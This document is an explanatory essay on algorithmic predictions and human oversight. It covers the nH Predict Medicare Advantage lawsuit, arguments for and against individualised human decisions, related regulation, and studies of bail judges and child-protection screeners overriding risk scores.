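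The newer models differ in safety. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency of high-risk breathing problems in 8% of responses, compared with 16% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% for Grok 4.1. Each figure comes from only 50 responses.

In about 60% of the free-form answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, the advice depended on something the patient could check or report, such as a blood sugar reading. A doctor would wait for the patient's reply, which might reveal the unusual detail, but the test ended after one message.

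## Predicted recovery times and the refusal of nursing care

An insurer that misses an unusual detail in a patient's case can stop paying for care. Many older Americans who break a hip or have a stroke spend weeks in a nursing facility before they can manage at home. Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, covers these stays while they are medically necessary. Under Medicare Advantage, a private plan provides the Medicare benefits and decides how long to keep paying.

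UnitedHealth Group sells these plans. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long a patient will need care, based on what happened to similar patients. Patients and their families have sued, alleging that the company used these estimates to cut off care the patients still needed. No court has yet decided whether that is true.

### What nH Predict does

UnitedHealth Group's own *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) gives the fullest description of nH Predict. For a patient in a nursing facility, the tool estimates the length of stay, how intensive the therapy will be, how much the patient will improve and the risk of a return to hospital. It also estimates where similar patients went afterwards and how much help the patient will need there. Staff and families can use this to arrange home care or order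 safety equipment in good time.

About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with the patients and facilities. A coordinator can approve more days but cannot refuse them. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 physicians, called medical directors. According to the company, only these physicians refuse care, and they apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient rather than relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use the tool to help schedule reviews of whether a patient still needs to be in the facility, but they have the final say on the dates.

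Even on this account, in which the tool itself doesn't refuse coverage, its prediction can affect who gets it. A patient with a short predicted stay will probably have a first review sooner and may have more reviews. If each review had a 5% chance of ending in a wrong refusal, the risk would be 5% for a patient reviewed once and 19% for a patient reviewed four times (1 − 0.95⁴).

The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits that Lokken entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle, had physical therapy that July, and received further services that the company did not cover. It denies nearly all the other important allegations. The table compares its position with the allegations that the judge summarised in the U.S. District Court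 for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025).

| | Patients allege | UnitedHealth answers |
|---|---|---|
| Who refuses care | nH Predict, in place of physicians | Only physicians, without relying on the tool |
| How closely staff follow it | Staff must keep to rigid criteria or risk dismissal | Denied; coordinators use clinical judgement to schedule reviews |
| Appeals | Over 90% of refusals are reversed, but a new refusal soon follows | Denied; the figures seem to include other companies' plans |

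The judge also recorded that the company had denied any use of nH Predict. That is hard to reconcile with its later brief, unless the company was denying only the tool's use in coverage decisions.

InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* says the health news site STAT reported that internal documents showed managers telling clinical staff to keep stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. If so, staff had a reason to treat the estimate as more than a guide. The target would be harder to meet if patients varied more.

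### When the average is right

The table uses invented numbers to show how long each of 100 past patients, all with records much like a new patient's, actually needed in a nursing facility.

| Days needed | Patients | Total days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 300 |
| 15 | 30 | 450 |
| 20 | 15 | 300 |
| 30 | 15 | 450 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 |
| All | 100 | 2,000 |

The average is exactly 20 days. An insurer that budgets 20 days for each of the next 100 such patients will get the total right, but only 15 of them need 20 days, while 60 need less and 25 need more, some much more. If the insurer stopped paying on day 20, those 25 patients would lose 450 days of care between them. The budget balances because the 60 who go home early use 450 fewer days in total than budgeted, but their early recovery doesn't help the patients who still need care.

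The average is least useful for the patients the insurer has to decide about, because still being there after day 20 is evidence that the original prediction does not fit them. By day 20, the 60 patients who recover quickly have gone home. Of the 40 who remain, 15 are ready to leave that day and 25 (63%) are not. Those 25 need 38 days on average, so the best estimate for them is another 18 days.

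A target of 1% looks odd against this spread. For a single patient, 1% of 20 days is about five hours, and only the 15 patients who need exactly 20 days would meet it. Managers might instead have applied the target to a coordinator's average. The standard deviation of the stays in the table, a measure of their spread, is 11.9 days. For a coordinator with 100 patients, the average would typically differ from 20 by about

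$$\frac{11.9}{\sqrt{100}}\approx 1.2\ \text{days}$$

This is 6%, so a coordinator who let every patient stay as long as necessary would come within 1% of the target only about one time in seven. Anyone who met the target regularly would have to be changing when patients left.

Cutting off care would also make the tool look more accurate than it is. If payment stopped on day 20, the insurer would record 40 stays of 20 days, 25 of them for patients who needed longer. The recorded average would fall to 15.5 days. A system refitted on those records would predict 15.5 days for the next patients, and if payment then stopped at that point, the next average would be 13.7 days. As with the pneumonia patients who had asthma, the records would reflect how the institution had treated people rather than what they needed. UnitedHealth opposed handing over documents about nH Predict's design, and it is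 not publicly known whether naviHealth refits it on such records.

### Why reversed refusals do not give an error rate

The alleged reversal rate of over 90% does not show how often nH Predict is wrong, because it covers only refusals that someone appealed. Suppose a plan refuses care to 1,000 patients, 20 of them appeal, and 18 win. The reversal rate is 90%, but the share of all refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 1.8%, if the 980 patients who did not appeal were all rightly refused, to 99.8%, if they were all wrongly refused.

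Patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the share of all refusals that were wrong. However, appealing is hard for someone who is old, ill and about to lose a bed, so many patients with good cases may give up. A reversal also does not always mean that the refusal was wrong when the physician made it. The patient may have got worse since, or the facility may have sent better records.

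The patients' other allegations, if true, would distort the count further. The patients say UnitedHealth issues a new refusal whenever a patient wins, so one person could account for several reversals. They also say it pays the few claims that get near the end of the appeals process, which would add reversals that no independent reviewer ordered.

A refusal of care is different from a predicted recovery time. nH Predict also produces estimates for patients whose care the plan never refuses, and the company says that physicians make the refusals without using the tool. Measuring the tool's error would require comparing its estimates with how long all patients needed care, including those who left early because payment stopped.

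A reversal rate above 90% would still be alarming, because it would mean that nearly everyone who managed to appeal was entitled to more care. It would also be a good reason to examine the refusals that were not appealed. Independent doctors could review 300 refusals chosen at random, enough to estimate the share of wrong ones to within about six percentage points. That estimate would cover the whole process, not just the software.

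### What the lawsuit can settle

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the patients' seven claims because they would have used state law to regulate matters covered by federal Medicare standards, which override most state laws on Medicare Advantage plans. The two surviving claims are that the company broke its contract with members and that it broke the "implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing", a duty not to defeat the purpose of a contract. Both rest on the company's own documents, in which it told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

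Patients must normally finish Medicare's four levels of appeal before suing, and none of these patients had. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excused them because the alleged cycle of refusals and late payments would make it almost impossible for anyone to finish, and because some patients had allegedly become worse or died after losing care. At this stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling is not a finding that they are.

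The surviving claims are narrower than the public argument about the case. They concern whether physicians made the decisions, as the insurer had promised. The insurer could have broken that promise even if its tool were perfectly accurate, and might have kept it even if a physician refused care carelessly without using any tool. Any verdict may therefore reveal little about how accurate nH Predict is.

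The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, settled a dispute over which documents UnitedHealth must hand over. The judge granted the patients' requests at least partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, lists analyses of nH Predict, projected savings, and the pay and performance reviews of coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth must also identify the staff who took part in refusing care to 300 potential members of the class. These materials will not be public, but the pay and performance records could help the patients' lawyers find out whether the company rewarded staff for following the predictions.

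Some of the documents go back to January 2017, before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019. The judge wanted a baseline, partly because a US Senate subcommittee had reported in 2024 that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and the tool. That finding does not isolate the software's effect, because naviHealth also brought its own staff and review procedures, and the pandemic began within months.

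The patients now have a theory of damages that doesn't depend on each person's recovery. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that members overpaid for their plans, because they would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review. UnitedHealth responded with the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The patients objected that this came years too late, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed the defense in its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September. The company also argues that the patients' circumstances are too individual for a class action. This is slightly awkward given the accusation that it treated them all as averages, but the argument is consistent with its conduct if physicians did assess each patient.

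No judge has certified the class. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to request certification and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Those dates may have changed, because Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order on 18 September.

### A right to be an exception

The contract claims depend on what one company happened to promise. Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that people should be protected even without a promise. Every rule fitted to data fails for some people, and nobody can list them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. High accuracy does not help a particular person, since accuracy is an average. Software also repeats the same mistake each time it assesses the same person, whereas one employer may hire an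 applicant whom another has overlooked. Cen and Raghavan conclude that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule fits a particular person, and must take more care to rule out an exception when the possible harm is greater.

They propose three tests: individualisation, uncertainty and harm. A hypothetical woman of 84 has a broken hip and a predicted stay of 20 days, based on the 100 patients in the table. She lives alone up a flight of stairs. Her surgical wound became infected on day 12, and it is now day 20.

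A prediction is individualised if it takes account of the facts that matter for her. If the tool used only her age, diagnosis and mobility on arrival, its prediction is not individualised. But adding facts reduces the number of comparable patients. If 20 of the 100 similar patients lived alone with stairs and one in ten of those had an infection, only two comparable patients remain. Cen and Raghavan likewise point out that when a health-care system predicts from similar patients, a more detailed description leaves less evidence behind the prediction.

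The second test, uncertainty, separates questions that more information could settle from those it could not. A therapist can find out today whether the patient can climb stairs, but nobody can be sure whether her wound will heal in one week or three. Based on the records alone, there is a 63% chance that a patient still in the facility on day 20 needs to stay longer, and her infection probably raises that chance.

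Harm determines how much uncertainty is acceptable. If the plan pays for a week she does not need, it loses some money. If it stops a week too soon, she may fall on the stairs or face a bill she cannot afford. Cen and Raghavan do not give a formula for weighing these, but decision theory has a standard one. Let *p* be the chance that she still needs care, *H* the harm of wrongly refusing it and *C* the cost of paying for it unnecessarily. Refusing is the better choice only if

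$$pH<(1-p)C\quad\Rightarrow\quad p<\frac{C}{C+H}$$

If a wrong refusal is nine times as bad as an unnecessary payment, the plan should refuse only when the chance that she needs care is below 10%. Her chance is 63%, far above that threshold. The same prediction would be good enough for deciding when to order a handrail, because a handrail that arrives a week early harms nobody.

She does not have a right to stay as long as she likes. If a therapist watched her climb the stairs safely and a doctor found the wound closed, the plan could stop paying without violating the right, even if she fell the following week. But a plan that decided by tossing a coin would violate it even if the coin gave the correct answer. The right is therefore useful where no one can prove a mistake, as when a defendant kept in jail can never show that they would have come to court.

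The legal precedent that Cen and Raghavan examine most closely is *Lockett v. Ohio* (1978), a US Supreme Court case on the death penalty. Sandra Lockett had waited in the getaway car while an accomplice shot a pawnbroker during a robbery. Ohio law required a death sentence unless the judge found one of three listed mitigating circumstances, and Lockett's minor part in the killing was not on the list. The Court overturned the sentence, holding that defendants facing death are entitled to an individualised decision. The Ohio statute was not fitted to data, but it still left no way to take the decisive fact into account.

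*Lockett* strongly supports the principle but does little for a patient in a nursing facility, because the Court relied on how serious and irrevocable an execution is. It has since extended the idea to life sentences without parole for juveniles, but not to ordinary prison terms, let alone insurance. Cen and Raghavan can reply that their right is meant to vary with the harm, but they leave the question of how much harm is enough for other work.

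### The case against a human decision for everyone

Many people would protect exceptions by guaranteeing that a person makes or reviews the decision. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues against making this a general right. Huq begins with the strongest kind of case for it. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused housing assistance until one conscientious official looked into it. Huq accepts that the official corrected a real injustice, but argues that the law should be judged by all the errors a system produces, not by one person's case.

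Human review also creates errors. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, and a reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The review corrects 40 errors and introduces 95, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to 105. Reviewing only the cases people appeal does not solve this, because people with weak cases appeal too. Huq expects wealth, knowledge and social class to predict who appeals at least as well as the merits of their cases do. Mistaken reversals can also harm other applicants, since a benefit paid to someone who does not qualify may be unavailable to someone who does.

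Huq's main historical example is criminal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, a simple set of written rules, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. This shows that discretion can make decisions less consistent, but it is weaker evidence that the decisions became less accurate, because there is no agreed correct sentence to compare them with.

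The argument from total errors also assumes that all errors are equally harmful. If a wrong refusal in the example is nine times as harmful as a wrong approval, the harm before review is 450 units (50 × 9). After review, there are ten wrong refusals and 95 wrong approvals, so the harm is 185 units (10 × 9 + 95). Review more than doubles the number of errors but cuts the harm by more than half. If both kinds of error were equally harmful, Huq would be right to oppose it. Studies of bail and child protection provide evidence of how well reviewers perform.

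Huq would usually prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" to a right to a human one. Calibration normally means that predictions match what happens on average, so the 20-day estimate in the table is perfectly calibrated even though it is too short for 25 patients. A calibrated probability would be more useful. If the system reported on arrival a 25% chance of needing more than 20 days, and updated it to 63% for patients still there on day 20, the plan would have good reason not to stop paying automatically.

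The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. Cen and Raghavan do not require a human decision-maker. Software could respect the right they describe if it properly accounted for the uncertainty in its predictions, for instance by approving care whenever a prediction was uncertain. A human reviewer who accepted every prediction without looking at the patient would fail to respect that right.

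### Rules that require an individual assessment

Several laws already adopt part of the principle. A Medicare rule issued in April 2023 and applied to coverage from 2024 requires Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient, including the medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare issued guidance applying this requirement to software that predicts length of stay. A plan may use such a prediction to help it decide, but cannot end care on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient and find that the patient no longer qualifies.

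This comes close to what the three tests required for the woman on day 20. It came too late for Lokken, whose care was in 2022. The patients who sued also can't use their remaining claims to enforce Medicare's standards, because Judge Tunheim limited those claims to the company's own documents.

California's SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, has applied since January 2025. Health insurers that use AI to review whether care is necessary must ensure that it does not base its decision "solely on a group dataset". The AI must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. Because of the word "solely", a tool that slightly adjusted a group average for one fact about the patient might comply, although it would still be wrong for many patients. The law may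 also offer little protection to Medicare Advantage members because of the federal provision that defeated most of the claims in *Lokken*.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has a wider scope. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other laws authorise. Even under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the result.

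In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The ruling narrowed the gap that "solely" might again seem to leave for organisations whose employees approve whatever the software recommends. By the same reasoning, a European insurer could not rely on a physician's signature if the predicted length of stay had in practice determined the decision.

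The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine too readily), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. High-risk uses include health insurance pricing and public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services. It is less clear whether they include a private insurer's estimate of how long a patient should stay in a nursing facility.

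These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment has postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

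## When people overrule a risk score: bail judges and child-protection screeners

In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no research that had separated good overrides from bad ones. Two later studies of people at work come closer to doing this, but their results seem to conflict. Most bail judges in one American city did worse than the risk score they overruled, while child-protection screeners in Pennsylvania often disregarded scores that a software fault had made wrong.

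### The bail decision

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025), examined 37,855 of these decisions, made by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The law there told judges to release most defendants and to base the decision only on the risk of misconduct, not on guilt or punishment. Misconduct meant missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime.

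Software gave each defendant points for facts such as age, earlier convictions and pending charges. It turned the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. A 6 for a new arrest triggered a recommendation to detain, which about 16% of defendants received. The judge saw the scores on a risk report that also listed facts the software did not use, including the defendant's address, details of the alleged offence and any warning from the officer who prepared the report. Judges usually decided from this report, before a video hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

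The judges were free to disagree with the software and often did. They detained 12% of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. In a typical group of 100 defendants, they would overrule the software to detain about ten people and to release about nine.

### Misconduct that nobody can observe

Researchers can't easily count how many of these overrides were right, because they can see whether a released defendant comes to court but not whether a jailed defendant would have. This is the selective-outcome problem, in which the decision under study determines which outcomes researchers can observe. Assuming that a jailed defendant would have behaved like released defendants with the same score means assuming that the judge noticed nothing important beyond the score, which is what the study is supposed to find out.

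Judges also differ in strictness. One who releases only the safest half of defendants will see little misconduct without being especially good at prediction. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate:

$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here *M*ⱼ is the share of judge *j*'s released defendants who went on to commit misconduct. The second term is the share who would have done so if the court had released the same number of people, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who is stricter than the software but agrees with its ranking gets a difference of zero. A positive difference means that the judge's choices led to more misconduct than releasing the same number of people by score would have.

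The second term includes people whom judges jailed, so it has to be estimated. The researchers used the fact that judges worked rotating shifts. Which judge a defendant got was close to random among people arrested at the same time and place, so all the judges saw a similar mix of cases. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Take all defendants with scores up to some cut-off. A judge who released every one of them would reveal the true misconduct rate of the whole group.
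2. Few judges release everyone, but many come close. Plot each judge's misconduct rate against the share of the group that the judge released, draw a straight line through the points, and read off its value at 100%.
3. Repeat this for other cut-offs, until the results cover the release rates of all the judges.

The line gave a misconduct rate of 13.8% for the 84.5% of defendants whom the software recommended releasing. If a judge also released 84.5% of defendants and 16% of those released committed misconduct, the judge's misconduct rate would be 2.2 percentage points higher than the score's.

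### Ninety per cent of judges

About 90% of the judges did worse than the score, or at least 78% after allowing for sampling error. On average, their disagreements with it raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The result depends on extending a line beyond some of the data. When the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated limits for the remaining defendants, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the score.

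An even less flattering result is that about 69% of judges did worse than a lottery. Releasing people at random would give a misconduct rate of 14.7%, the estimate for all defendants, however many the court released. The rate among the people whom judges actually released was 15.9%. Since they released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that the people they jailed would have been safer than the people they let go:

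$$\frac{14.7-0.83\times 15.9}{0.17}\approx 8.8\%$$

This result is much less certain. The estimate of 14.7% could easily be two percentage points too low. At 16.7%, the same calculation gives about 21% for the jailed defendants, which would mean that judges were jailing riskier people. The share of judges who did worse than a lottery could be anywhere from about 41% to 97%.

Other aims, such as preventing violence even if more defendants missed court, don't seem to explain why judges did worse than the score. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violent crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the score. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial disparities, so the less accurate ones were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

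The other 10% of judges did better than the score. A few of the 62 judges might have done so by luck, but a judge's performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well (a correlation of 0.64 after correcting for noise).

### What the better judges used

To find out what set the better judges apart, Angelova and colleagues split the judges into those who almost certainly did worse than the score and everyone else, a group broader than the 10%. On average, the misconduct rate was 3.5 points above the score's in the first group and 1.5 points below it in the second.

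The better and weaker judges overrode the software about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, but they differed in how they used other information and in the conditions they set. The weaker judges were more likely to detain people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were also more willing to release people whose reports included a warning from the pretrial officer, although that warning does predict misconduct. They set cash bail more often, even though the risk report had no information about what the defendant could afford. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race.

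The weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After a weaker judge handled the case of someone arrested for a killing or another serious violent crime while on bail, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though a different judge had usually granted the bail. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after such cases.

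These differences explain only part of the gap. Of the weaker group's 3.5 points, only about one could be predicted from anything in the risk report. Much of the rest is probably due to inconsistency, which Grove and Meehl had blamed for experts' poor results. The better judges' advantage was equally hard to trace to the report. Years of experience made no clear difference. Police work was the only background that did, and former officers were less likely to be in the better group.

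### An earlier simulation and a later trial

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a well-known study of bail in New York City, had already shown inconsistency in judges' decisions. The researchers trained a system on past cases and simulated the results of letting it decide. They also relied on the near-random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges. In the simulation, the system could cut crime, mainly missed court dates, by up to about 25% without jailing more people, or jail about 42% fewer people with no increase in crime.

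*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools in court, describes where the New York judges went wrong. They released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They also gave too much weight to the current charge, whether it was minor or serious. A model trained to imitate the judges did better than they did because it applied their usual habits without the day-to-day variation. A later analysis of the same data by the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that replacing judges' decisions only where they made systematic mistakes clearly improved on judges alone. Whether replacing all their decisions would help depended on how one weighs jailing against crime.

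The New York result shows what a system might achieve if people obeyed it. The mid-Atlantic study measured what happened when people were free to overrule the score. Neither shows that scores always beat judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised trial of a bail score in a working court. The court followed the score's recommendations 70% of the time, and its error rate was about the same with or without the score. A related analysis found that the score alone would have made more errors than the court did, mostly by being too harsh. But Grimon and Mills (2025) note in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge, who may have been one of the better ones.

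### A hotline with faulty scores

The child abuse and neglect hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, receives about 15,000 calls a year, according to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021). A screener decides whether each report needs an investigation, using what the caller said and the county's records on the family, such as earlier reports and criminal history. There are hundreds of data items, so in August 2016 the county introduced a score from 1 to 20 to summarise them. The score estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home or reported again. If the score for risk of removal is 18 or more, the screener needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

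The county later discovered that the software had been misreading some records. Live database queries had returned zeros for facts that were in the files, so a family with a long history could look as if it had none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. Deliberately showing screeners wrong scores would have been unethical, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to study how screeners respond to them.

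De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports, using data from before and after the software arrived. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those on families already under investigation. The screeners clearly paid attention to the new score. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but not the same kinds of reports as before. Among those whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

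Yet the screeners did not follow the wrong scores blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. When the correct score would have made an investigation mandatory, they investigated about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high. When the software wrongly labeled a report for mandatory investigation, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that label. Among reports below the highest scores, they investigated those with overestimated scores about as often as those scored correctly.

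The screeners may not have realised that any score was wrong. The correct score summarises the county's records, so anyone who read those records and gave little weight to the score they saw would tend to agree more with the correct score than with the faulty one. The screeners' own reading of the files still protected families from many of the software's errors, but this is not evidence that people can recognise a wrong score by looking at it.

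### What happened to the children

De-Arteaga and colleagues judged the screeners mainly against the corrected score, which is itself a prediction. To measure outcomes, they used whether the investigator opened a case, which the county calls accepting a family for service. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated risk and for 15% of the others. The screeners therefore seem to have been right to investigate many of the families whose scores were too low.

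However, another employee of the same agency decides whether to open a case, and may be influenced by the same family history. The measure also excludes reports that nobody investigated, so it would not count harm to a child whose high score a screener had dismissed. This is the same selective-outcome problem as in bail, and here the researchers could not correct for it. The study cannot show whether the screeners' overrides would have improved on a score that was working properly.

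### Why the two studies differ

The most obvious explanation, though it can't be the whole one, is that the screeners had access to other information. They could look up the facts that the software had lost, and they had also learned to work from the records before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider both factors important, and wonder whether staff hired later would do as well. The bail judges also had information beyond the score, but most of them used it badly, and the better and weaker judges had the same kind of risk report.

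Feedback might matter too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that volunteers in one laboratory study, who were told after each case whether they were right, predicted reoffending about as well as software. People did considerably worse in studies without immediate feedback. Judges never learn what the people they jailed would have done, and screeners may hear nothing more about a family they decided not to investigate. This lack of feedback may help explain why experience improved judges so little, but neither the study of judges nor the study of screeners tested it, and there is no evidence that it explains the difference between the two groups.

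Incentives probably influence both groups. A judge may face public anger over a crime by a released defendant, but nobody can identify a jailed defendant who would have been harmless if released. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that recommending leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, apparently by changing how much a judge risked by making them. Screeners have a similar reason to fear missing an abused child, and they needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss the highest scores. This could be why they corrected low scores more than high ones. But fear of blame doesn't explain why judges chose the wrong people to jail. It should make a judge stricter overall, and Angelova and colleagues removed that effect by comparing judges with the score at the same release rate.

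The best explanation is that the two groups faced different kinds of error. In Allegheny, a score was wrong if it didn't match the records, which a careful reader could discover the same day. In the bail study, a decision was wrong if it failed to predict what a person would do months later, which nobody could look up at the time. A screener who did nothing but recalculate the score correctly by hand would fix every faulty score and look perfect in the Allegheny study, while a judge who did the same would only match the score's accuracy. The two findings are therefore compatible, and the same person could be good at catching gross faults and bad at identifying ordinary exceptions.

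Some of the exceptions that judges make rest on real facts. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for simple rules that would reproduce the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions did not fit any good rule. The researchers read the files for a sample of these, and every one involved an error in the data, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. This shows that magistrates notice things the data leave out, but not whether the magistrates reacted correctly, because the study did not follow what the defendants did next.

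### Rescuing every exception and still losing

Even a judge who caught every real exception could do worse than the score. Suppose a score gives the right recommendation for 850 of 1,000 defendants. Of its 150 errors, 20 are broken-leg cases. One low-scoring defendant, for example, has sold the house and bought a one-way ticket abroad. The judge spots all 20. But the judge also overrides the score in 100 other cases that seem unusual, and the score was right in 80 of them. (All the counts are invented.)

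| | Cases | Score right | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken-leg cases, all overridden | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Other overrides | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| No override | 880 | 770 | 770 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 810 |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 81%. If *E* is the number of exceptions rescued, *n* the number of other overrides and *q* the share of those that are right, the change in the number of correct decisions is

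$$E+n(2q-1)$$

If *E* is 20 and *q* is 20%, the judge breaks even at about 33 other overrides. Each one beyond that reduces the number of correct decisions by 0.6 on average.

The overrides might still be worth having if the exceptions are especially serious. Outside the 20 exceptions, they add a net 60 errors, so each exception would have to matter more than three times as much as an ordinary error. It would be better to keep the 20 and prevent most of the 100 by allowing overrides only for clear-cut reasons, as Grove and Meehl suggested.

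### A trial in Colorado

Results from a third agency are more favourable to human decision-makers. Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For 17 months, the teams could see a risk score for some families but not for others. The trial included 4,681 children, and no fault affected the scores.

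Children whose families had a visible score later had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries. The difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.068), but a combined measure of hospital visits associated with maltreatment also improved, and that change was just significant (*p* = 0.046). Hospital records cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, so this comparison avoids the selective-outcome problem. New reports and removals from home did not change significantly.

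The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of those with high scores. The score summarised a family's history but did not include the current allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could get a low score, even though the law required an investigation. A family with a high score might already have an open case. The workers' notes suggest that they paid more attention to what had changed in the family when they had its history summarised for them.

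In effect, the child-protection score lacked the decisive fact in every case, and the workers knew what that fact was and where to find it. Judges had less to add to the bail score because it already included the type of charge and the criminal record. Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the child-protection score did better than the score would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because letting the score decide for a third group of families was not legally or practically possible.

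### Green's case against relying on oversight

Many laws and policies rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that staff may use their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that there is no good evidence for any of these approaches. People often accept wrong advice and reject good advice, and training reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. Explaining how a system reached its answer can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

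Green sees a basic contradiction in adopting software because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to judge when the software is wrong. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, partly because they could disregard it. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and a judge's freedom to ignore it is not enough to justify those changes.

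The second part of the argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none, because it makes a poor system seem safe and shifts blame to junior staff. After a false facial-recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed sloppy detective work. Later research supports the worry about false reassurance. In two experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), the 7,651 participants on the whole considered algorithmic legal decisions as fair as human ones if a person had reviewed them, even minimally.

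Green may overstate how readily officials defer to software. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges rely too heavily on scores, which they often override, and in Virginia a sentencing score's influence declined over time. This weakens one of Green's reasons but not the conclusion, since the mid-Atlantic judges often overrode the score and mostly made things worse.

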